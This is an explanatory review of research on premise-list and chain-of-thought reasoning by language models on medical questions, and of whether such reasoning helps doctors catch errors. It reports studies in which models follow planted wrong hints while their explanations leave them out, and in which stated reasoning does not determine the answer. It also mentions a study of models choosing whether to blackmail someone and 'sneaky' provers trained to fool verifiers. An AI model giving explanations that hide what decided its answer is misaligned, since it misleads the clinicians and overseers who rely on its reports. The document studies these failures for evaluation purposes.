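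Small models had more trouble with the structure. Across four models with under 4 billion parameters, the average F1 score on trial reports was 0.54 for direct answers, 0.59 for chain-of-thought and 0.52 for the quasi-symbolic prompt. Format was part of the problem, since 12% to 25% of the quasi-symbolic responses contained no usable answer. Jullien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 500 worked examples of each style, which narrowed the gap by raising the average to 0.64 for quasi-symbolic and 0.68 for chain-of-thought.

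One worked example shows how a free-form answer can contain a syllogism. A trial requires participants to have a vitamin D level below 40 ng/ml, and the model has to judge the statement that the trial excludes patients with a vitamin D deficiency. In the sample chain of thought, the model reasons that deficiency means a level below 40, so these patients qualify and the trial report contradicts the statement. The model reaches the right answer from a wrong definition, since doctors usually put the cut-off for deficiency at 20 or lower. Labelling that definition as a major premise would make the mistake easier to find but wouldn't change the score.

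*AI Consilium* cites a study by Sonoda and colleagues in which prompts with an explicit clinical reasoning structure led to more accurate diagnoses than direct prompts on the same radiology cases. This comparison does not show whether structured reasoning is also more accurate than free-form reasoning.

Many medical questions may not need written reasoning. Zhan and colleagues tested a prompt called selective chain-of-thought, in which the model first decides whether a question requires reasoning and answers directly if it doesn't. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on MedQA changed little, from 64.7% to 64.0%, while the time needed fell by 29%. Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.5 points on MedQA but gained 5.7 points on a set of 244 questions from Spanish exams. Across two models and four datasets, the selective prompt cut the time by 13% to 45%.

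In an experiment that varied how much Qwen2.5-7B wrote, from about 100 to 600 words per question, accuracy rose until the reasoning reached roughly 200 to 300 words, then fell. A premise pipeline that lists every rule that could apply, as MedLA's premise agent does, may therefore produce more text than is useful, especially when a question only asks for a fact.

### Strong reasoning models

All these comparisons depend on what counts as answering without reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may reason in writing even when a prompt asks it not to. They found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent this. When they told 29 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time.

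A model asked for a direct answer may still reason first, which can hide most of the benefit of reasoning. Ariel and colleagues compared chain-of-thought with direct answers that they only requested and with ones that they forced by preventing the model from reasoning first. For the most accurate of their 36 models, a commercial one with its reasoning mode off, chain-of-thought scored 2.7 points higher than the requested answers and 16.0 points higher than the forced ones. In about one in five pairs of models, changing the baseline also reversed which model gained more from chain-of-thought.

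The clinical text study got direct answers only by asking for them, so some of its "direct" scores probably include reasoning. This is especially true for models such as DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering under either prompt, so the step-by-step prompt mostly adds a second explanation. The comparison with MedLA may have the same problem. Llama alone scored 56.3% on MedQA, slightly higher than with chain-of-thought prompting, and it may have written out some reasoning in both cases.

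Ariel and colleagues note that users can no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models, so a syllogism prompt can only change the form of the reasoning these models already do, or add a second account after it. A fair test would therefore leave reasoning on in both conditions, ask for premises in only one, and set the same limit on total tokens for both. No such test seems to have been published on the strongest reasoning models of late 2026. The closest evidence is still a 60-question test in which DeepSeek-R1 answered nine more questions correctly with MedLA, but that test did not hold computation equal.

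## Whether the stated premises produced the answer

Accuracy scores can't show whether a model used the premises it wrote, so researchers delete a stated reason from the question, add a hint, or edit the reasoning itself, and check whether the answer changes.

### Deleting a reason from the question

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 MedQA questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their score for a question q and a model m is

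CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q \ c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Here C is the set of cited concepts, A(q) is the answer to the full question, and A(q \ c) is the answer when concept c is removed from the question. The score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer.

One question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and answered that tests would show a low level of parathyroid hormone. It cited five concepts:

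| Concept removed | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|
| Abnormal features (jaw and palate) | No |
| Heart defect | Yes |
| Mother's substance use | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism (too little parathyroid hormone) | Yes |

The score is therefore 3/5, or 0.6. Across all models and questions, Bolla and colleagues report that 23.3% of cited concepts made a difference. The share was 21% when the answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong. They conclude that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards.

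*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of three commercial models on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with a redaction marker and asked again. The table gives percentages and also includes a separate experiment with wrong hints.

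| Model | Accuracy, full question | Accuracy, one quotation redacted | Steps whose redaction changed the answer | Wrong hints followed | Wrong hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 90 | 10 | 74 | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 78 | 12 | 80 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 84 | 11 | 85 | 0 |

Only about one step in ten seemed to affect the answer. Afolabi and colleagues also found that redaction corrected 14% to 31% of wrong answers but made only 5% to 11% of right ones wrong. They take this as a sign that the stated reasons were often not the real ones. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers, so in total redaction spoiled more answers than it corrected, and accuracy fell for all three models.

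### Why a real reason can look idle

A patient may have both a low eGFR and metabolic acidosis, either of which would rule out metformin. Deleting just one finding leaves the answer unchanged, so each would count as irrelevant even if a doctor had relied on both. Only deleting the two together would show that they matter, and neither study did that.

Afolabi and colleagues' worked example has this problem. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. They redact "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, so the edit should not change the diagnosis.

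Models may also have memorised the answer in training. MedQA is public, and a model trained on one of its questions can still reproduce the answer when a few words are missing. An unchanged answer could therefore mean that the model memorised it, that the remaining text contained enough evidence, or that the model never used the stated reasoning.

A changed answer is also hard to interpret, because deletion produces a different and sometimes odd question, and because answers can change by chance. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same question ten times with nothing removed, an average of 88% of runs gave the same answer across the six models. Two runs on the same question would therefore disagree at least 12% of the time. If the removal test used the same settings, chance could account for about half of the 23.3%, and Bolla and colleagues describe no control for this.

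Chance may also explain why the score was higher for wrong answers. When a model assigns similar probabilities to several answers, it is more likely to get the question wrong and more likely to change its answer whatever the researchers delete. The newborn case seems to be such a question. When Bolla and colleagues reworded it without changing any facts, GPT-4o-mini gave a different answer to one of the three versions. The printed case also never mentions DiGeorge syndrome, so it is unclear what they removed to test that concept.

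They also compared the models with each other. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but only 9% of the concepts cited by either model were cited by both. Two lists of five with one concept in common would score 11%. The 9% is weak evidence that the models reason differently, because a model's own lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% when it answered the same question again. The measure probably treats different wordings as different concepts.

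### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Researchers can also introduce a known influence and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues showed each model three solved examples in which the right option was always B, followed by a question whose right option was not B. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but the pattern had hardly any influence on the answers.

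Explicit hints had a much larger effect. When the prompt included a wrong hint, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", the models chose the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT-5's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%. Neither ChatGPT-5 nor Gemini acknowledged the hint in any of the 100 explanations. Claude acknowledged it in about half, and followed the hint equally often with or without acknowledging it.

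The program detected acknowledgements by searching for set phrases, so it may have missed subtler ones. The prompt allowed only two to four sentences of reasoning and presented the hint as fact, so following the hint wasn't absurd. Still, a reader who saw only the medical reasoning couldn't have known what had decided the answer.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of misleading sentence on 8,627 questions. One asserted a wrong answer, and the other gave fabricated clinical evidence for it. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the bare assertion and 21% after the evidence. The assertion also misled two open models more often than the evidence did.

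On a subset of 1,153 questions, the three models left the assertion out of 73% to 93% of their visible replies, and the fabricated evidence out of 10% to 54%. They mentioned the misleading sentence much more often in their reasoning traces (the working that a model writes before its reply), in 81% to 98% of them. But the companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full traces.

A fabricated laboratory result can be listed as a minor premise, where a reader can check it against the record. A premise list is most likely to omit a hint such as "Somebody wrote that the answer is B", which had the larger effect, because the hint doesn't belong in a syllogism about the patient. On a ward, the equivalent might be an old misdiagnosis that doctors have copied from note to note.

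### Editing the reasoning itself

A researcher can test whether the written reasoning affects the answer by altering the reasoning and keeping the question the same. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 models on four medical benchmarks in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They cut off half of a model's reasoning, deleted a step, swapped a decisive word, inserted an irrelevant sentence or reordered two steps. They then removed the answer and had the model continue from the edited text.

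The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models changed by at most 1.6 points. Llama 3.1 8B went from 51% to 50%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 82%. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning decorative, meaning it does not determine the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes how the model reached its answer, and note that decorative reasoning may still help a reader check the answer.

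This is the strongest medical evidence that a model's stated reasoning can have no effect on its answer, but the test could have missed an effect. The models could keep writing after the edits, so they could restore a missing step before answering. Most of the edits removed or rearranged text rather than replacing a true statement with a false one. Average accuracy can also stay the same when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

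Xu and colleagues then edited the questions, for example by changing "acute" to "chronic" or "reports fever" to "does not report fever". Across 11 open models, the new detail appeared in the reasoning only 10.5% of the time. In 72.9% of cases, the detail was absent from the reasoning and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged that keeping the original answer was defensible for 98.5% of them.

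When asked which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B made an error in its reasoning by discussing the acute form instead. In a pipeline that states its premises, this would be a false minor premise, probably carried over from a more familiar question.

The same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, depends heavily on its reasoning in other tasks. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer over the best alternative fell. For Llama, it fell by 84% on chained logical inferences and by more than 96% on arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B, which got 99% of the logic problems right, corrupting the reasoning instead made that preference about 50% stronger.

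Llama may rely less on written steps in medicine because it can recall many of the answers. But the methods also differ, since Ye and colleagues measured the model's preference immediately after the corrupted step, before it could correct the error.

The way researchers write their edits also affects the result. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied models facing choices such as whether to blackmail someone. It reports that handwritten replacement sentences had little effect, while replacements that the model generated itself sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The handwritten sentences often clashed with the surrounding text, and the model ignored or overrode them. A crude edit to a premise might likewise make the premise look unimportant.

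### Is chain-of-thought an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning alone doesn't explain an answer. For it to do so, they require that each step makes a difference, that the answer depends on the steps, and that the reasoning includes every critical cause. They also want the reasoning to meet standards such as logical correctness, but concede that this isn't strictly necessary, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

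Part of Barez and colleagues' argument is that a model computes many things in parallel, while its text presents one sequence of steps. A model might find the square root of 144 by recalling the answer, calculating it and matching the problem to similar ones, all at once. Deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from its written reasoning would then not change the answer, because the model could still reach 12 another way. They conclude that the text is at best a partial account of the computation.

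They also estimate that 14 of 35 recent medical papers using chain-of-thought nevertheless made central claims that depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. Their examples from law include prompts that guide a model through a syllogism.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava challenge the hint tests behind much of this case, which an earlier version of the paper had also used. They argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short account of a complicated computation leaves things out. To test whether such reasoning still matters, they measured

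indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Here x is the question without the hint, c is the reasoning the model wrote without seeing the hint, c_h is reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint but without mentioning it, and p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. If c_h did not influence the answer, replacing c with c_h would not change p. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the effect of this swap differed from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. None of the datasets was medical.

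In a similar experiment on medical questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad showed that written reasoning can carry the influence of a misleading sentence it doesn't mention. They took 40 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter model had followed such a sentence without mentioning it, and pasted the opening part of each under the same question with the sentence removed. When the sentence had offered fabricated evidence, the first third of the trace was typically enough to make the wrong answer as likely as not. It took nearly three quarters of the trace when the sentence was a bare assertion.

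Zaman and Srivastava also found that models are more likely to mention a hint at least once if given more attempts. With the professor's hint, one small model did so within 16 attempts about 90% of the time, but the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped with less obvious hints. The automatic judge that looked for mentions agreed poorly with the researchers' labels. More importantly, a doctor who reads only one answer may still not see the hint mentioned.

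Barez and colleagues now accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but maintain that any notable amount is dangerous. This is closer to Zaman and Srivastava's position than the papers' titles suggest, since Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and reasoning can influence an answer and still omit what decided it. For someone checking a premise list, such an omission is serious whether or not it is called unfaithfulness, because every listed premise can be true while the real cause of the answer is missing.

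### What a staged pipeline changes

In a staged pipeline, the developer chooses what the model receives in each call, and so has some control over whether the answer depends on the stated premises. If the question in SR-FoT's last call is just "Can this patient take metformin?", only the minor premise gives the patient's eGFR, so changing that premise should change the answer. But a MedQA question includes the whole case, so the model can answer from the case and ignore the premises.

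No published study seems to have tested a medical premise pipeline by corrupting one of its premises. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) found only one clinical study that tested stated reasons by removing them, and that study used multiple-choice questions.

The closest medical study adds suggestions instead of altering premises. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) interrupted simulated consultations between AI agents at points where the diagnosis was shifting. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from 50% to 48% in one experiment, and from 60% to 32% in another with only 25 cases. These results show that text inserted midway can change a diagnosis, but not that the agents' own premises determine it.

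Two studies outside medicine offer better designs. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) edits a structured block of reasoning, leaves the original input visible, and has the model give only its final verdict so that it can't repair the block first. Some of its prompts also tell the model to trust the block if it conflicts with the input. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a stricter criterion, under which the answer must change to the one the altered step implies, not just change. It also includes a control that alters a random stretch of text.

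In a medical pipeline, the altered step would be a premise such as the patient's eGFR. Rerunning the last model call with the original premise would show how often the answer changes by chance.

Even a clear result would show only whether the answer depended on the premises. The imaginary system that advises against metformin for almost everyone over 75 might state a false eGFR cut-off of 60 because the patient is 80, then apply that cut-off in its last call. Correcting the cut-off would change the answer, so the premise would pass the test even though the patient's age had determined the answer. A researcher could detect this by changing the age in the case history, keeping the eGFR the same, and checking whether the stated cut-off changes.

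Making a model follow its premises more closely can also make it less safe, because a premise may be wrong. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes giving a model false medical evidence that presented a toaster as a treatment. After about six mentions, the model's internal representation of "toaster" resembled that of a real treatment. A pipeline that always followed its premises would likewise use a miscopied eGFR. Taking the value from the record instead, without reporting the change, might protect the patient, but the premise list would no longer explain the answer. It would be safer for the pipeline to stop and report that the premise and the record disagree.

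## Whether a premise list helps people catch errors

A premise list can help a reader find a mistake even if the list didn't influence the model's answer. A doctor who doubts a recommendation given without premises has to accept it, reject it or work the problem out herself. With a list, she can correct one premise and see how much of the argument still holds. But a list draws attention to the premises it includes, and the mistake may be a missing premise.

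### Four true premises and a missing drug

Suppose a 68-year-old woman has a simple urinary infection and a pipeline recommends the antibiotic trimethoprim:

1. Trimethoprim is a standard treatment for a simple urinary infection if the bacteria are sensitive to it.
2. This patient has a simple urinary infection, and the laboratory found that the bacteria are sensitive to trimethoprim.
3. Adults with an eGFR above 30 can take the usual dose.
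4. Her eGFR is 70.
5. So she can take trimethoprim at the usual dose.

If her doctor knows that the eGFR of 70 is a year old and the latest result is 25, the doctor can correct line 4. The doctor then has to reconsider the dose, but lines 1 and 2 still support the choice of drug.

Suppose that all four premises are true, but the patient also takes methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis. The antibiotic and methotrexate both interfere with the body's use of folate, a vitamin that bone marrow needs to make blood cells. Together they can cause a severe and sometimes fatal shortage of blood cells, so the doctor should choose another antibiotic. The methotrexate is a defeater, as the bodybuilding was in the argument about kidney function.

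A doctor who checks line 1 against a guideline and lines 2 and 4 against the laboratory reports will find nothing wrong. She may then feel that she has checked the recommendation. If she had seen only the word "trimethoprim", she might have checked the patient's drug list instead. Experiments so far have only partly answered whether doctors behave this way.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study of this bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from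 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how doctors respond to errors in a language model's advice. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

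Doctors who received flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. If the reasoning score averages all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those three fell by about 28 points.

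The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that in an earlier simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

### Whether an explanation protects them

The trial in Pakistan didn't vary how ChatGPT explained its advice. Jabbour and colleagues varied the explanations from an image-based system in a randomised study in 2023. According to *AI Consilium*, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians in that study less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *AI Consilium* also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained substantial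 errors.

Explanations can also make little difference when the advice is mostly good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest medical trial to a test of premise lists. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The other three each saw GPT-4 output in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses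 with a short justification for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis correct (%) | Radiologists' gain over working alone (points) | Wrong diagnoses followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75 | 5.0 | 25–31 |
| List of five | 65 (first on the list) | 2.5 | 63–80 |
| Chain of thought | 80 | 12.2 | 30 |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the chain-of-thought group did significantly better than the radiologists who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors judge when to override the model.

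The last column doesn't support that conclusion very well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a chain of thought as with almost no explanation. Some of the chain-of-thought group's advantage probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought and 95.8% with the list, and the chain of thought no longer had a significant advantage.

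The result for the list of five is more worrying for anyone designing a premise list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list created an illusion of completeness. They cite research on fault trees (branching diagrams of what might have gone wrong), which suggests that people become less likely to think of a missing possibility as the diagram shows more possibilities. The trial didn't test this explanation directly. GPT-4 also got more cases wrong in the list format, and the additional mistakes may have been tempting ones. A premise list gives reasons for one answer instead of several possible answers, but it could still produce the same illusion if readers mistake four relevant considerations for all of them.

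### Citations that seem to support the answer

A premise is easier to check when its source is attached. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how 46 physicians in dermatology used such sources. Each physician first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system that retrieves passages from guidelines and textbooks, and rated whether each cited passage supported that answer before deciding whether to change their own.

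Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table shows what the physicians did when they disagreed with CORA and one of the two was right.

| Situation | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
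| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When the citations seemed to support an answer, physicians accepted good advice more often and resisted bad advice much less often. The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the citations weren't randomly assigned. A physician already inclined to believe CORA may have judged its sources more generously. No group saw the answers without citations.

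Chanda and colleagues think the dangerous citations are those that fit the topic without establishing the answer. A guideline on urinary infections, cited for line 1 of the trimethoprim argument, would be an example. It is a real source for a true rule, but it doesn't establish whether this patient can take the drug.

In both studies, doctors working with a model did no better than the model alone. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, and the physicians who used CORA did not surpass CORA. Doctors who accepted a model's right answers and caught most of its wrong ones would have outperformed it. *AI Consilium* describes two more randomised trials, published in 2025 and 2026, in which doctors working with a model did not automatically do better than the model by itself.

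### Finding planted errors in different layouts

In two studies outside medicine, people looked for errors in the same kind of reasoning laid out in different ways, and the two studies had opposite results.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people judge GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic questions. They planted one error in some of the reasoning and left the rest correct. The table covers four of the six formats they tested.

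| Format | Preferred overall (%) | Planted errors located (%) | Correct reasoning wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 22 | 95.5 | 7.7 |
| Plan, then its execution | 26 | 57.1 | 19.2 |
| Ordered sub-problems | 22 | 90.5 | 20.8 |
| General template, then its application | 14 | 52.2 | 17.4 |

The template format most resembles a syllogism, because it states a general pattern and then applies it to the case. Participants located barely half the errors in it. They most often chose the sub-problem format as best for locating errors, but it produced the most false alarms.

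Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so the gap in false alarms between 7.7% and 20.8% amounts to about three responses. The gap between 95.5% and 52.2% is harder to attribute to chance. However, participants saw all six formats applied to the same problem and could have spotted an error by comparing them. The planted errors were all wrong calculations or false premises. Participants could also choose "missing reasoning step" as the error type, but it was never the right choice, so the experiment doesn't measure how well readers notice omissions.

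Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found that structured layouts helped students find errors. They randomly assigned 125 students to one of four layouts for solutions to school mathematics problems. Students who read ordinary text located the faulty step 66.1% of the time. Those who used a diagram of linked steps, which resembles a logic tree, located it 85.2% of the time, and those who used two other interactive layouts did so about 80% of the time. Average time per problem ranged from 58 seconds with the diagram to 65 with the text, but none of the time differences between pairs of layouts was significant.

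Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which contained an error. A student who marked every solution "incorrect" would have been right 90% of the time, more than the 85.6% that students achieved with the best layout. With only one correct solution per student, the study shows little about false alarms, though guessing can't explain the gains in locating the faulty step. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a copying mistake.

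The studies' results may differ because Zhou and colleagues changed more than the order of the text. Their interactive layouts kept the original problem and a summary of its key numbers beside the reasoning, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared, so readers could quickly compare a step with its source. A medical equivalent would show each minor premise next to the part of the record it came from. For readers to see the methotrexate, it would also have to show the drug list, because none of the five lines draws on it.

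A tidy layout can also make reviewers too lenient, as it may have done with SR-FoT's syllogisms.

### What patients trust and how doctors check

Patients also read medical answers from language models, and few can judge a medical rule. In a further experiment, Afolabi and colleagues had three models each answer 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. The last two columns show how closely lay trust followed the physicians' ratings across questions.

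| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Trustworthiness (lay people) | Correlation of trust with accuracy | Correlation of trust with logical consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 3.98 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 3.83 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Lay people trusted the three models almost equally, although the physicians saw clear differences in accuracy. Lay trust in ChatGPT's answers rose with their logical consistency but had almost no relation to their accuracy. Lay people also tended to find its more accurate answers harder to understand (a correlation of −0.37). If readers generally trust consistent answers more, a premise list could make a false argument more convincing by showing how well its steps fit together.

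These correlations are rough because raters within each group agreed only moderately, with a reliability of about 0.5. Even a perfect underlying match between the groups would therefore appear as a correlation of about 0.5, so Gemini's 0.47 is close to the maximum. With only 30 questions, ChatGPT's 0.03 could reflect a true correlation of nearly 0.4. The models wrote short plain answers without lists, and nobody asked the lay raters to look for mistakes.

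Doctors have more ways to check a model's answers. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice in Germany. The trainees most often checked a model's output against guidelines and other established resources. They also used their own expertise to judge whether an answer was plausible. Some opened the sources that the model cited, or questioned it further. But one said that to notice a mistake, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge".

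Fourteen of the trainees stressed that the doctor still makes the decision. But seven described the danger of accepting a plausible answer uncritically, and three of them admitted that a model had strongly influenced them. Several linked the risk to working alone, since a general practitioner often has no senior colleague to ask. These accounts describe what doctors believe they do and don't measure how many errors they catch.

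Comparing a premise with a guideline is a good way to find a false rule, but it is unlikely to reveal that methotrexate is missing from the list, because the rule about trimethoprim is correct. Many trainees in the interviews formed their own view first and then used the model to confirm or challenge it, which may work better here. A doctor who has already gone through the patient's drugs can compare them with the list and notice what is missing.

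### Training models to write checkable reasoning

Developers can also train a model to write reasoning that is easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) sets up this training as a game between two models. A prover writes a solution to a problem, and a verifier scores how convincing it is from 0 to 1. The prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The aim is a helpful prover that is always correct and convincing, and a verifier that no sneaky prover from the same family of models can fool. Training large neural networks this way is not guaranteed to reach that point efficiently.

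Training one model to be both correct and checkable can make it less accurate, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) instead uses a fixed model to solve the problem and trains only a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to verify. The paper reports that this improved legibility without lowering accuracy, but it assessed the gain in legibility only qualitatively and left a study with human readers to future work. It also suggests another possible cause of the tax, which is that provers in the ordinary prover-verifier game did not reason before writing their proofs.

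A translator could turn a strong medical model's answer into a premise list in the same way, but premises written after the answer would not have influenced it.

Omissions would be hard for this kind of training to handle. A sneaky prover should produce arguments like the five lines about trimethoprim, in which each premise is true but the advice is dangerous. A verifier could learn to reject those lines only if x included the patient's drug list.

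### The trial that is still missing

No published trial seems to have compared a premise list with free prose or a bare answer for doctors reviewing medical advice. A trial could randomly assign doctors to the three formats and give them all the same cases, patient records and recommendations. Identical recommendations would avoid the main problem in the radiology trial, where the quality of the advice changed with the format. The prose and the list should also contain the same rules and facts, so that only the layout differs.

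Researchers would need to measure how many wrong recommendations doctors catch and how many correct ones they reject. Suppose that 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong. When the reasoning is written as prose, doctors catch 8 of the 20 and reject 4 of the 80 correct ones. With a premise list, they catch 12 but reject 16. If every caught error leads to a right decision and every rejection of correct advice to a wrong one, doctors make 16 wrong decisions with prose and 24 with the list, even though they catch more errors with the list.

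Checking a premise list also takes time. A list that takes two minutes to check might help doctors catch more errors in an experiment, but doctors in a busy clinic might not read it. The trial should record how long doctors take, and perhaps repeat some cases under a realistic time limit.

A study would need about 170 judgements of wrong advice per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 40% to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level. If each doctor judged four wrong recommendations, that would take at least 43 doctors per format, and more in practice because judgements by the same doctor tend to be similar.

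The wrong recommendations should include false rules, wrong patient facts, invalid inferences and omissions, and the study should report results for each type separately. A premise list could help doctors catch a false rule, such as a false eGFR cut-off, but make them more likely to miss an omission, such as the methotrexate. An average over both types might then show no effect.
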